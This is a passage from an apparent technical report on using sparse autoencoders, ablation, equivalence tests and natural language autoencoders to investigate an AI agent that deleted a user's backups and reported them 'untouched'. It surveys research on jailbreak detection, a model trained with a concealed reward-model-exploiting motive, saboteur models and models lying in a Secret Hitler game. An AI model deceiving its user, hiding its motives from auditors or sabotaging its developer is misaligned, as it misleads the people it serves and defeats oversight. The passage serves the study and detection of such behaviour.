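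Averaging reconstruction error over a transcript can hide a single poorly reconstructed token. In a 10,000-token transcript with an FVU of 0.20 throughout, changing one token to 0.90 raises the average by only 0.00007. The highest value in the suspicious message is more informative, but it tends to be higher in longer messages. If the tokens were independent, an ordinary 20-token message would have an 18% chance of containing at least one token above the 99th percentile. The fair comparison is therefore with the highest values in honest messages of about the same length. Tokens from one transcript resemble each other, so the number of transcripts in the reference set matters more than the number of tokens. With 200 honest transcripts, only two lie beyond the 99th percentile.

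### The backups message, token by token

Suppose the dictionary was trained on web text, and the agent's last message was "Your backups are untouched", followed by an end-of-turn marker. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Token | Squared distance from mean | Squared error | FVU | Percentile, web text | Percentile, honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 80 | 16 | 0.20 | 48 | 40 |
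| backups | 120 | 24 | 0.20 | 48 | 40 |
| are | 60 | 15 | 0.25 | 75 | 52 |
| untouched | 100 | 42 | 0.42 | 99 | 88 |
| End-of-turn marker | 400 | 48 | 0.12 | none | 55 |

The marker has the largest squared error, but the dictionary reproduces it best in relative terms. Pooled over the whole message, the total error is 145 and the total squared distance is 760, which gives an FVU of 0.19, a little better than typical web text. The marker accounts for more than half of that 760, and without it the pooled FVU is 0.27.

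The word "untouched" stands out when each token has its own row. In web text, 1% of tokens have higher reconstruction error, compared with 12% in honest status reports. If the errors of the four words were independent, a four-word passage would contain an error that high about 4% of the time in web text and about 40% of the time in honest status reports.

The dictionary fits the agent's status reports poorly, including the truthful ones, so the investigator has reason to distrust a null result on any of them. The high error is not evidence that this report differed from the others. Without the honest reports for comparison, the investigator could easily have mistaken its 99th-percentile error for a clue.

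The error also doesn't show whether the missing part affects the agent's next word. To check that, the investigator can replace the activation on "are" with its reconstruction and measure how much the probability of "untouched" changes. This applies Gemma Scope's preferred measure to a single token.

### The energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether a dictionary can reveal that an input is unfamiliar. They expected such an input to be hard to reconstruct, or to activate more latents than usual, or both. Their energy score adds the two:

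$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here *s* is the median squared error on the dictionary's training text, *fᵢ* is the value of latent *i*, and *pᵢ* is the fraction of training examples on which that latent was active. The logarithm is larger for latents that were active less often. It is 0 for a latent active on half the examples, 4.6 for one active on 1% and 6.9 for one active on 0.1%. Suppose an input has twice the median error and three active latents, with *p* = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and values of 2, 1 and 1, respectively. Its energy is 2 + 4.4 + 4.6 + 6.9 = 17.9.

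To get text that was certainly unfamiliar, Suresh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a language model, and trained SAEs on the same stories. The stories should contain no typos, so the researchers added some, one to each affected word, by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a letter from an adjacent key or changing capitals. At layer 6, passages with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct latents than clean ones. With typos in half the words, mean energy was 568.7, compared with 527.9 for the same text without typos.

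The score was also fairly consistent across training runs and layers. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points gave nearly identical distributions of energy, although their individual latents differ. Chance differences between training runs can determine whether a dictionary has a latent for deception, but they seem to matter much less for measuring fit. On text with typos in 80% of the words, scores from different layers mostly marked the same passages as unfamiliar.

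Milder changes were harder to detect. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training set. The AUROC was 0.815, so a clean passage would score higher than one with typos nearly one time in five. With typos in 80% of the words, the AUROC was 0.999. The Mahalanobis distance, a simpler measure that uses no dictionary, reached 0.762 at 20% and 0.982 at 80%. It measures how far an activation is from the training average, adjusted for how much each direction normally varies. The dictionary improved detection, but an investigator without a good one could get much of the same warning from the raw activations.

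Small changes to an input can still lower a model's accuracy a lot. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words of multiple-choice exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. They didn't measure how well the energy score detects typos at that rate in Llama. On the TinyStories text, Llama's mean energy rose from 771.8 to 858.9 with typos in 80% of the words, and the scores for clean and altered text overlapped more than in the small model. The researchers think Llama's training data probably contained many typos.

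The score gives an investigator limited information about reconstruction error because it combines the error with a term for the active latents, and Suresh and colleagues give no separate figures for the error. The error term equals 1 for an input with the median error, but the average score for clean text was 527.9. Taken literally, the formula implies that nearly all of the score comes from the active latents. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that scaling puts the two terms on a similar scale. The rise from 527.9 to 568.7 could therefore reflect a large increase in error or hardly any.

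The other limit is that the small model and its dictionary were trained on the same clean stories, so typos were unfamiliar to both. In the backups case, the input would be unfamiliar only to the dictionary. The model's activations may then be orderly but made up of features for which the dictionary has no latents. The typo experiment doesn't show how far the energy would rise in that situation.

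### Successful and failed jailbreaks

The paper's jailbreak experiment is closer to a real incident. Suresh and colleagues gave 9,938 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, and another language model judged 4,571 of them successful. They applied a chat-trained dictionary of 65,536 latents to the last token of each prompt. Of the 100 latents most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful jailbreaks and 5.3 on failed ones. They conclude that successful jailbreaks are further from what the model knows.

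The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The researchers picked those latents because they correlated with success, so successful prompts were bound to have more of them. The gap is too wide to be chance, but unfamiliarity may not be the cause. A latent for role-play or fictional framing would also correlate with success if those techniques work, and a dictionary trained on conversations could represent both very well. OpenAI's toxic persona latent, learned from ordinary web text, was active on this kind of jailbreak.

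Successful prompts also activated more latents overall, a result that doesn't depend on the selection. The signal was weak, though. A classifier that used only the number of additional active latents sorted 67.8% of the prompts correctly, compared with 54% for calling every prompt a failure. All of this evidence comes from counting latents. The paper reports no reconstruction error for the jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that error would have been a useful warning. The researchers also didn't compare jailbreaks with harmless prompts, which was not their aim.

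Counting active latents also doesn't work for TopK dictionaries, because the number is *k* on every token and can't rise. For this reason, Suresh and colleagues used only dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, and they list this as an assumption of their method. The number can vary in JumpReLU dictionaries, such as those in Gemma Scope, but their paper includes no tests of these.

With a TopK dictionary, an investigator can look at which latents are active instead. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They averaged the latent values over each class's training images, then scored a new image by the cosine similarity between its latents and the average for its predicted class. For one of their two classifiers, the average AUROC on images of unfamiliar things was 0.924, compared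 with 0.894 for the best of seven established methods. It was only 0.726 on SSB-Hard, whose images closely resemble the training classes.

In the backups case, the method would compare the latents on the agent's message with their average over honest reports. A false report in the agent's usual wording would also closely resemble the honest ones, so the weak result on SSB-Hard is probably the relevant one. Karmacharya and colleagues also found that images with added noise or blur were easiest to tell apart from normal images in the earlier layers and largely overlapped with them in the last layer. An investigator who measures fit at only one layer could therefore miss a mismatch at another.

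### Steering only when the error is low

Chatzoudis and colleagues used per-input error to decide whether to trust a dictionary at all. They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify photos without special training. Their method multiplies every active latent of a TopK dictionary by a factor γ, decodes the change and adds it to the image's activation with weight λ. With α = λ(γ − 1), and *c* the constant in the decoder, the result is:

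$$x' = x + \alpha\,(x - c) + \alpha\,(\hat{x} - x)$$

The constant *c* is close to the average activation, so α(*x* − *c*) pushes the image away from the average and exaggerates what is distinctive about it. The remaining part, α(*x̂* − *x*), adds the reconstruction error to the activation. The useful push is about 1/√FVU times as long as the error, so it is 2.2 times as long at an FVU of 0.21 but shorter than the error at 1.93.

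The researchers trained one dictionary on three image collections. With the smaller of two CLIP models, steering raised accuracy by 3.56 percentage points on CIFAR-100, where the average FVU was 0.21, and by 3.09 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where it was 0.44. Accuracy fell by 2.95 points on CUB-200, a collection of bird photos, where the FVU was 1.93. The dictionary's training data included the bird photos, but CUB-200 has only about 6,000 training images, while the other two collections have 150,000 between them. An investigator can't assume that a dictionary fits an input just because its training data included similar text.

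Next, they applied the same dictionary to six image collections it was not trained on, and added a gate that leaves an image unsteered if its FVU exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold without labels, at a chosen percentile of the FVU on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images. The table shows accuracy with the threshold at the 90th percentile.

| Collection | No steering | Every image steered | Only low-error images steered | Share steered |
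|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79% | 45.78% | 51.80% | 0.1% |
| Food101 | 80.72% | 81.06% | 80.72% | 0% |
| Flower102 | 63.70% | 64.11% | 63.70% | 0.1% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53% | 79.72% | 78.44% | 2.3% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61% | 30.76% | 30.39% | 54.2% |

The gate prevented the two large losses, on Aircraft and SUN. It also rejected nearly all of the food, flower and object images, where steering had helped slightly. High reconstruction error was therefore a correct warning in two collections and a false alarm in three. On EuroSAT, the gate passed more than half of the images as reliable, but accuracy still fell below the unsteered level.

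Small differences in this table deserve little weight, because the rows of the original table can't all come from runs with the same settings. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy was 1.1 points lower with the loosest gate than with every image steered, but that gate left only 0.7% of the images unsteered, which can't change accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

The gate also shows why each format needs its own reference set. A threshold at the 90th percentile should reject about 10% of ordinary images, but this one rejected 15% of Tiny-ImageNet and less than 0.1% of CIFAR-100 because it came from both collections pooled together. Likewise, a threshold from pooled file listings and status reports could be far too lax for one and too strict for the other.

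High reconstruction error damages steering directly, because the steering formula adds the error to the activation. It affects a search for latents less directly, since a dictionary could reconstruct a satellite image poorly overall and still have an accurate latent for roads.

### Harmless inputs with high error

Developers of jailbreak detectors have also used reconstruction error, by training an autoencoder only on harmless inputs and treating any input with a high error as an attack. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this method on three models that take both images and text. The average AUROC over six kinds of attack that the detector had never seen was between 0.97 and 0.98 on each model.

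Their autoencoder reconstructs a list of probabilities, one for each layer, in which a linear classifier estimates how likely it is that the model regards the input as unsafe. The classifiers discard everything unrelated to safety, so a high error means that the pattern of safety judgements is abnormal. A sparse dictionary instead reconstructs the whole activation, so its error can come from unusual formatting, a foreign language or medical vocabulary just as easily as from an attack.

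*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) shows this problem in JailDAM, an earlier detector. JailDAM uses an ordinary autoencoder rather than a sparse dictionary, and it takes general-purpose features from outside the model under attack as input. The researchers trained it on harmless questions about everyday images, then tested it on attacks and more questions of the same kind. When they added two new kinds of harmless input, medical images with questions and plain text instructions, the AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that were really attacks, fell from 0.949 to 0.569. Some of the drop in precision comes simply from having more harmless inputs that could be flagged by mistake, but AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of harmless inputs in the test set.

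The mean error was 0.099 on familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 on jailbreak attacks and 0.166 on the harmless X-rays. The plain text instructions were also new to the detector, but their error stayed low. The researchers attribute this to the instructions being simpler.

On a harder benchmark, training a second autoencoder on attacks and scoring each input by the difference between the two autoencoders' reconstruction errors raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. An investigator does something similar by comparing the incident with honest transcripts in the same format, though comparing errors on honest and deceptive transcripts would be closer to the two-autoencoder method.

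### A warning about the dictionary is not a sign of misbehaviour

The medical images were false alarms for an attack detector, but the same alarms would correctly warn an investigator that the tool does not fit the input. The autoencoder had learned nothing about X-rays, so a search of its internals for an explanation of the model's behaviour on an X-ray would deserve little trust. The energy scores from the small model's dictionary averaged 600.4 for Shakespeare and 558.0 for modern poetry. By this measure, Shakespeare was more unusual than stories with half their words misspelt. Shakespeare's writing is not an attack, but a dictionary trained on children's stories surely fits it badly.

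By Bayes' rule, high reconstruction error on the agent's message is evidence that the model was hiding the truth only if deceptive reports have high errors more often than honest ones do. In the worked example, 40% of honest four-word reports would contain a token as badly reconstructed as "untouched". If the figure for deceptive reports were also 40%, the error would not change the probability of deception. Measuring that figure requires examples of deceptive reports, and an investigator who has those can train a probe for deception, which addresses the question much more directly.

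High reconstruction error can warn that the dictionary fits an input badly, and using it this way requires no examples of deception. The warning affects only how much the null result counts. Suppose the search's detection power, 0.28 in the four-step calculation, drops to 0.10 on an input that the dictionary fits badly. A null result then lowers a suspicion of 50% only to 49%, instead of 43%.

### Why a low error doesn't validate the null result

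Reconstruction error measures how much of the activation the dictionary misses, and a single concept is usually a small part of the activation. If an activation is at a squared distance of 100 from the mean, and concealment contributes a vector of length 1 that the dictionary omits entirely, the omission adds 0.01 to the FVU. If FVU on ordinary tokens were normally distributed with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.05, that would move a typical token from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The missing concept would need a length of about 3.4, a third of the activation's distance from the mean, to move the token to the 99th percentile on its own.

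Ranking tokens by reconstruction error can mislead, as the two-dimensional dictionary from the start of the report shows. It lost the concealment signal completely on "untouched", but the FVU there was only 0.09/4.09, or 0.02. The FVU was 0.06 on token 4, a harmless piece of code. An investigator who checked the tokens from highest error to lowest would have started with the code.

The refusal experiment gave a similar result, since the dictionary that lacked a clean refusal latent explained only six percentage points less of the variance. Absorption can stop a general latent from firing without adding any reconstruction error, and a misleading label adds none either. A low error is also reassuring only if error rises on unfamiliar inputs, and it doesn't always. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark of anomaly detectors for agents trained by reinforcement learning,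 caution that expressive autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, so the error is not a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

### Why a high error doesn't show what was missed

Error vectors in thousands of different directions can have the same squared error, so the size of the error doesn't identify what the dictionary missed. The 42 units of squared error on "untouched" could contain a concealment signal, but most features that could account for them would have nothing to do with lying. They could just as well reflect the model's record of how long the session has lasted, the style of the agent's reports or a faint trace of every file name in the transcript.

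A large error also doesn't mean that the latents on the list are wrong. If the missing part is at right angles to the concealment latent's encoder direction, that latent's activation is the same as it would be with a perfect dictionary, so its inactivity is as informative on a badly reconstructed token as on a well reconstructed one. The size of the error doesn't show whether this is so, but the probe test from the previous section can help. If a probe for concealment finds nothing in either the error or the reconstruction, most of those 42 units are probably irrelevant to the question, however badly the dictionary fits.

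## If removing a latent changes nothing, was it uninvolved?

If the investigators in the backups case ablate a concealment latent that was active and the agent repeats its false report, the agent may still have used that latent, because it may have had another way to produce the same sentence.

### Two routes to one message

Suppose two latents, A and B, both push the agent towards the false report. The agent's preference is the logit of "untouched" minus the logit of "deleted", and it writes "untouched" whenever the preference is positive. The table shows two ways the latents' effects could combine.

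| Routes left intact | Preference if either route is enough | Preference if the routes add up |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | +3 | +5 |
| A only | +3 | +2 |
| B only | +3 | +2 |
| Neither | −3 | −1 |

If either route is enough, ablating A or B alone doesn't change the preference. An investigator who tested one latent at a time would conclude that neither was involved, yet ablating both together reverses the message. If the routes' effects add up, each single ablation removes 3 of the 5 points, but the agent still writes the same word.

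*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these patterns OR and ADDER gates. A search that only disrupts components can't fully recover an OR gate, so the paper adds the opposite test, which starts from a disrupted run and restores components. With both routes off, restoring either A or B alone moves the preference from −3 to +3.

Fifty candidate latents make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so testing combinations one by one takes many runs. An investigator can instead ablate all fifty at once and, if the message changes, restore them in groups to find which ones matter.

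### Weak effects in real models

Researchers often find that single ablations do little. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that Gemma 3 4B adopts, reports without numbers that in a preliminary check, ablating one latent "rarely changed the behavior we knew it was tied to". It explains that several latents can share one feature, and that the model can recompute the same information at another token. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating a single unit in a small language model's first layer changed the log-probabilities of the model's predictions by less than 0.001, and attributes this to redundancy.

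Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small's activations at the last token of prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a key to", where the right answer is "Mary". Some latents responded to one particular name as the answer. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits on that name's prompts. Ablating fifteen together lowered the average preference over all prompts from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%.

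The fifteen-latent test is weaker evidence than it sounds for Munigety's conclusion that the model has redundant pathways. Each of the ten most selective latents corresponded to a different name, so on any one prompt the joint ablation probably removed only one or two latents that mattered. The test left the rest of the dictionary in place, and the fifteen latents accounted for only 31% of the variance.

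The effect also depended on the wording. When Munigety rephrased the sentences ("it was Tom who handed a key to"), the same latents were still strongly active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. (The 0.89 is a second measurement of the effect reported earlier as 0.67, so these figures are rough.) For the name "Sid", the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08, so a test of that latent on only the new wording would have found almost no effect.

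### Compensation after the edit

A model can also compensate for the ablation itself. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for single attention heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. The model compensated for the ablation of many heads in the later layers, but imperfectly.

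These experiments removed attention layers and heads, which are much larger than a latent, so the size of the effect for latents is uncertain. An investigator can estimate it by comparing the latent's direct contribution to the output with the total change after ablation. If the concealment latent directly adds 2.0 logits to "untouched", and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6, the rest of the model has offset the other 1.4, which is a reason to doubt the null result.

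### What the edit leaves behind

Ablating a latent removes its value multiplied by its decoder direction, which may be only part of the feature. Suppose a direction *p* represents concealment, and the activation has a component of 2.0 along it. The concealment latent has a value of 2 and its decoder overlaps with *p* by 0.55, so ablating it removes 1.1. Of the 0.9 that remains, 0.5 comes from a latent for official cover-ups and 0.4 is in the reconstruction error, which the standard edit is designed to preserve.

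Ablating the concealment latent leaves the signal at 0.9. If later layers respond to anything above 0.8, the agent's message will not change. Ablating both latents leaves the signal at 0.4, which is below that level. But if later layers responded to anything above 0.3, even ablating every latent in the dictionary would not change the message, because the error alone would keep the signal above 0.3. In an attribution graph, this influence would come from the error nodes.

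*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* addresses this by ablating directions instead of units. Removing the whole component along *p* takes away all 2.0, regardless of how the dictionary divided it among latents. This requires a good estimate of *p*, usually from a probe. According to Lin and Liu, causal claims from probes rely on the assumption, rarely stated, that an ablation removes all of the concept's content. An investigator who ablates only the concealment latent should at least report that the edit removed 55% of the signal.

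### Effects that never reach the text

An ablation can have an effect that the investigator's measurement can't detect. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes its most probable next token. If an ablation lowers the probability of "untouched" from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises "deleted" to 0.30, the model will still write "untouched" and the text won't change.

Eftekharizadeh ran into this problem when testing whether explanations draw on a planted hint. Each edit changed the activation along one direction at one token, and the model then generated its explanation with greedy decoding. The measured effect on the text was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons for Qwen3-1.7B, 2,975 of 2,988 for Qwen3-8B and 1,987 of 2,010 for Llama-3.2-3B. Some averages therefore had a confidence interval of [0, 0].

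Eftekharizadeh attributes zero-width intervals to quantisation rather than perfect precision. Text can change only in whole tokens, so any edit too small to change the top-ranked token scores zero. Scoring the finished text by its log-probability doesn't help, because identical texts get identical scores.

Eftekharizadeh found a nonzero effect in Llama-3.2-3B with a finer measurement, which compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without the edit. On a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself, erasing the hint direction had an effect of 0.0028, with an interval from 0.0022 to 0.0035. This is poor evidence that the model used the hint, because the effect is tiny and a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of it.

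Eftekharizadeh also confirmed that a deliberately large edit at the same place changed the text. This shows that the editing code works, but not that an edit of the size used in the experiment could change the text.

Random sampling avoids the all-or-nothing response of greedy decoding but needs many runs. If the agent repeats its false report in all 20 reruns after an ablation, the true rate of honest reports could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

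### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test checks only whether they rule out an effect of zero. The investigator chooses the smallest effect that matters, δ, before running the experiment, and concludes that the ablation made no important difference only if the whole confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ.

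An equivalence test needs a continuous measurement. Greedy text would pass automatically, because it would give an interval of [0, 0], which fits inside any band. Eftekharizadeh therefore computes equivalence only on next-token probabilities, using a band of ±0.10 fixed before opening the test data. The band was applied to the control directions to check that they had little effect.

For the backups case, the investigators could fix two possible final messages, "Your backups are untouched" and "I deleted your backups". For each transcript, they compute

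$$L = \log P(\text{untouched message}) - \log P(\text{deleted message})$$

and record how much *L* changes when they ablate the latent. Suppose *L* averages 4.0 before the ablation, so that the false message is about 55 times as likely as the true one. The investigators decide in advance that a latent matters if removing it changes those odds by a factor of about 1.5, which is a change of 0.4 in *L*. They then test three latents on 25 variants of the incident.

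| Latent | Average change in *L* | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Conclusion with δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | −0.05 | 0.5 | −0.26 to 0.16 | No important effect |
| Cover-ups | −0.05 | 1.5 | −0.67 to 0.57 | Undecided |
| Reassurance | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.35 to −0.15 | Real effect, too small to matter |

The concealment and cover-up latents have the same average, and neither differs significantly from zero, but only the concealment latent passes. The interval for the cover-up latent still includes a fall of 0.67, which would roughly halve the odds of the false message. With the same average and spread, the investigators would need about 75 variants to settle the matter. The reassurance latent has a statistically significant effect but still passes, because δ sets how large an effect must be to count as important. Removing any one of the three latents would probably leave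 the agent's greedy text unchanged, since none of the average changes comes close to 4.0.

A latent that matters only occasionally can have a small average effect. If ablation lowered *L* by 3 on one variant in ten and did nothing on the others, the average change would be −0.3, inside the band. The investigators should therefore also look at the incident transcript separately. Because its text is fixed, the change in *L* there is a single number with no sampling error.

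The choice of δ is a judgement about consequences, and choosing it after seeing the interval would let the result influence that judgement. Even a correct choice doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If either of two routes, A or B, is enough to produce the behaviour, ablating A alone has no effect, and more data will only narrow the interval around zero.

### Edits that work through an unused route

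*Many Are My Names* prefers steering to ablation because adding a signal works even if other latents carry the same one. Removing a whole direction also deals with this redundancy. But both methods can change the behaviour through a route the model was not using, as in the counterexample by Makelov and colleagues.

Lamsiyah and colleagues work through a version of this question using an activation with three numbers. The activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and the output is the sum of the second and third numbers. The first number distinguishes the inputs but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero on both inputs. The third causes the difference in output, which is 1 on A and 0 on B.

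Now take the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and copy A's component along it into B:

$$h_B' = h_B + v\,(v \cdot (h_A - h_B)) = (1, 1, 0)$$

The edit changes B's output to 1, the same as A's, which seems to identify the cause even though the third number, the one the model used, is still 0. The edit moved information from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, into the second, which is normally inactive.

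Ablation can go wrong in the same way. Removing *v* from A's activation gives (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. An investigator would conclude that the model needed *v*, although the two numbers in *v* contribute nothing to the output on A. Setting each number to zero separately reveals the mistake, since the output stays at 1 both times.

In an investigation, this error could produce a false explanation that makes a null result look more convincing. Suppose that ablating the concealment latent does nothing, while steering with a latent for careless file handling makes the agent report honestly. The investigators might conclude that carelessness caused the false report and stop looking for concealment. But the steering may have opened a route that was dormant during the incident. Lin and Liu note that researchers also assume, without saying so, that no such dormant routes exist.

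### What a strong ablation null supports

If the interval is narrow and inside the band, the investigators can conclude that, on inputs like those they tested, the agent's preference for the false report did not depend much on what the edit removed. They can't conclude the same about parts of the concept that the edit missed, or about copies of it at other layers and tokens.

A null result is weaker evidence that the model didn't use a concept when backups often hide the effect of ablation. Suppose 40% of the mechanisms a model uses have such a backup, and ablation detects 95% of the others. Ablation then detects 57% of all the mechanisms used, and with a 5% false-alarm rate, a null result lowers the probability that the model used the concept from 50% to 31%. If investigators remove the concealment direction at every layer and token where a probe can read it, and this cuts the share of mechanisms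 hidden by backups to 10%, a null result lowers the probability from 50% to 13%.

Such a broad edit is more useful when it leaves the message unchanged. If the message does change, the edit may have damaged the model generally or activated a dormant route, and the investigators would need to compare it with edits of the same size along unrelated directions.

Even a convincing null result doesn't settle the company's question of whether the false report was an innocent mistake. An agent could represent its message as false but write it anyway, out of a trained habit of ending every task with reassurance. Ablating the concealment direction would then leave the message unchanged, but the agent would still be deceiving its user.

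## What have published investigations found, and what did they miss?

Nobody can count what an investigation missed without knowing what it should have found. To know this in advance, researchers train a model to misbehave for a reason they chose, or prompt a model into an obvious lie. When a deployed model misbehaves, the cause sometimes becomes known later, but often it never does.

### A model with a planted motive

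In 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic built a test case that later studies have reused. It was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits that came from one hidden motive. The model did whatever it expected a reward model, the network that scores answers during training, to rate highly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how the target model acquired its motive. Its training text included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from chocolate in recipes to an aversion to recommending doctors. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must discover that the model knows its habits exploit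 errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post about the same research, explains that interpretability tools helped earlier auditors win by making it easier to trace the habits back to the training data. An earlier automated auditor, a language-model agent with a set of investigative tools, could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training text lacked the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE trained on the target's own data may be little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Adding the missing documents also works only for someone who knows which ones to add, as with the biology text added for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary.

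Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore reran the audit with an SAE trained only on generic text. They put it at a layer where other researchers had located a feature for reward-model bias, so the concept was probably readable there. The SAE did not reliably raise the auditor's win rate in any configuration. Reports that cited it mentioned latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not reward-model bias. An investigator reading those latents would have seen several symptoms without their cause, and nothing in the list would have shown that the cause was missing.

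### Descriptions instead of latents

The same paper introduced a tool that did better. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a short text. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser *V* receives one activation *h* and writes a description of it. The reconstructor *R* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the error small:

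$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Before this stage, the researchers trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense about an activation. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

Like a linear probe, an NLA needs neither a dedicated latent nor a label. But a description has room for only four or five points, and training rewards the verbaliser only for what helps to rebuild the activation, so it could easily leave out a concept that makes up a small part of the activation. The verbaliser also invents details. One description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur in the descriptions over several tokens and try to confirm them by other methods.

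Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of runs without seeing the target's training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE and the NLA were both trained on generic text, but the NLA still had an advantage because its verbaliser began as a copy of the target, which had already learned the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA's training drew out this knowledge.

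This is fine for uncovering a motive, since an investigator could copy a deployed model in the same way, but it is a problem for explaining a single incident. A mention of reward-model bias could come from what the verbaliser knows rather than from the activation it was given. The researchers acknowledge that a verbaliser could in principle describe structure that isn't there.

The win rates also depend on a grader, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers found that an earlier grader gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they revised its instructions until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. The change was reasonable, but it could only help the tools that read internals.

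The choice of layer mattered too. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the target often mentioned its specific biases but never mentioned reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had placed the main NLA just before the midpoint because of earlier work at that depth. An investigator without that information might well have chosen the later layer, where the same researchers trained their NLAs for standard Claude models, and would then have missed a motive known to be present.

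Some misses came from searching the wrong training data and had nothing to do with internals. Auditing agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of the training data. The agents seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched data from those stages when they had it.

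### What a failed audit is worth

These win rates estimate detection power, but only for one model and one demanding definition of success. If an audit never raises a false alarm, a failed run with an NLA would lower a 50% suspicion of a hidden motive to about 46%, while a failed run without an NLA would leave it above 49%.

Running more audits helps. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that the earlier automated auditor had a solve rate of 13% for single runs under conditions it calls realistic, and 42% when an outer agent combined the findings of many parallel runs. If runs failed independently, just four would include at least one success 43% of the time. The gain from "many" runs therefore looks modest, perhaps because the agents shared a weakness. The post reports that they tended to fixate on early hypotheses. The outer agent may also have failed to recognise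 correct answers that some runs found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their results are not directly comparable, because they used a different auditor and different software around it.

An audit's success rate on one planted motive may not apply to another. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models with implanted behaviours in 14 categories, such as sycophantic deference. Tools that read a model's internals could help its auditing agent, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model from outside. The agent's success also varied with the method used to train in the behaviour.

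Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-deployment audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless models. A human working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Including harmless models is a strength because it gives some information about false alarms, but the samples are small. The detection rate could be as low as 37% and the false-alarm rate as high as 78% (both limits at 95% confidence). The saboteurs were not trained to conceal anything, so the test also provides little evidence about whether the audit would catch an agent that deletes backups and denies it.

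### Latents labelled "deception" on models that lie

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked at latents while models were plainly lying. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler into a written transcript. The model reads five finished rounds and the start of a sixth, in which it is secretly the Fascist Leader and two other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them. The model will probably lose if it answers truthfully but may win if it lies. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only two of ten.

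The researchers then searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for those with labels related to deception and checked which of these were active on lies.

| Label of the latent | During the lies |
|---|---|
| Deception and betrayal | Silent on most examples |
| Falsehoods in political speech | Silent on most examples |
| Deception and manipulation | Silent on most examples |
| Misinformation in news contexts | Silent on most examples |
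| Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

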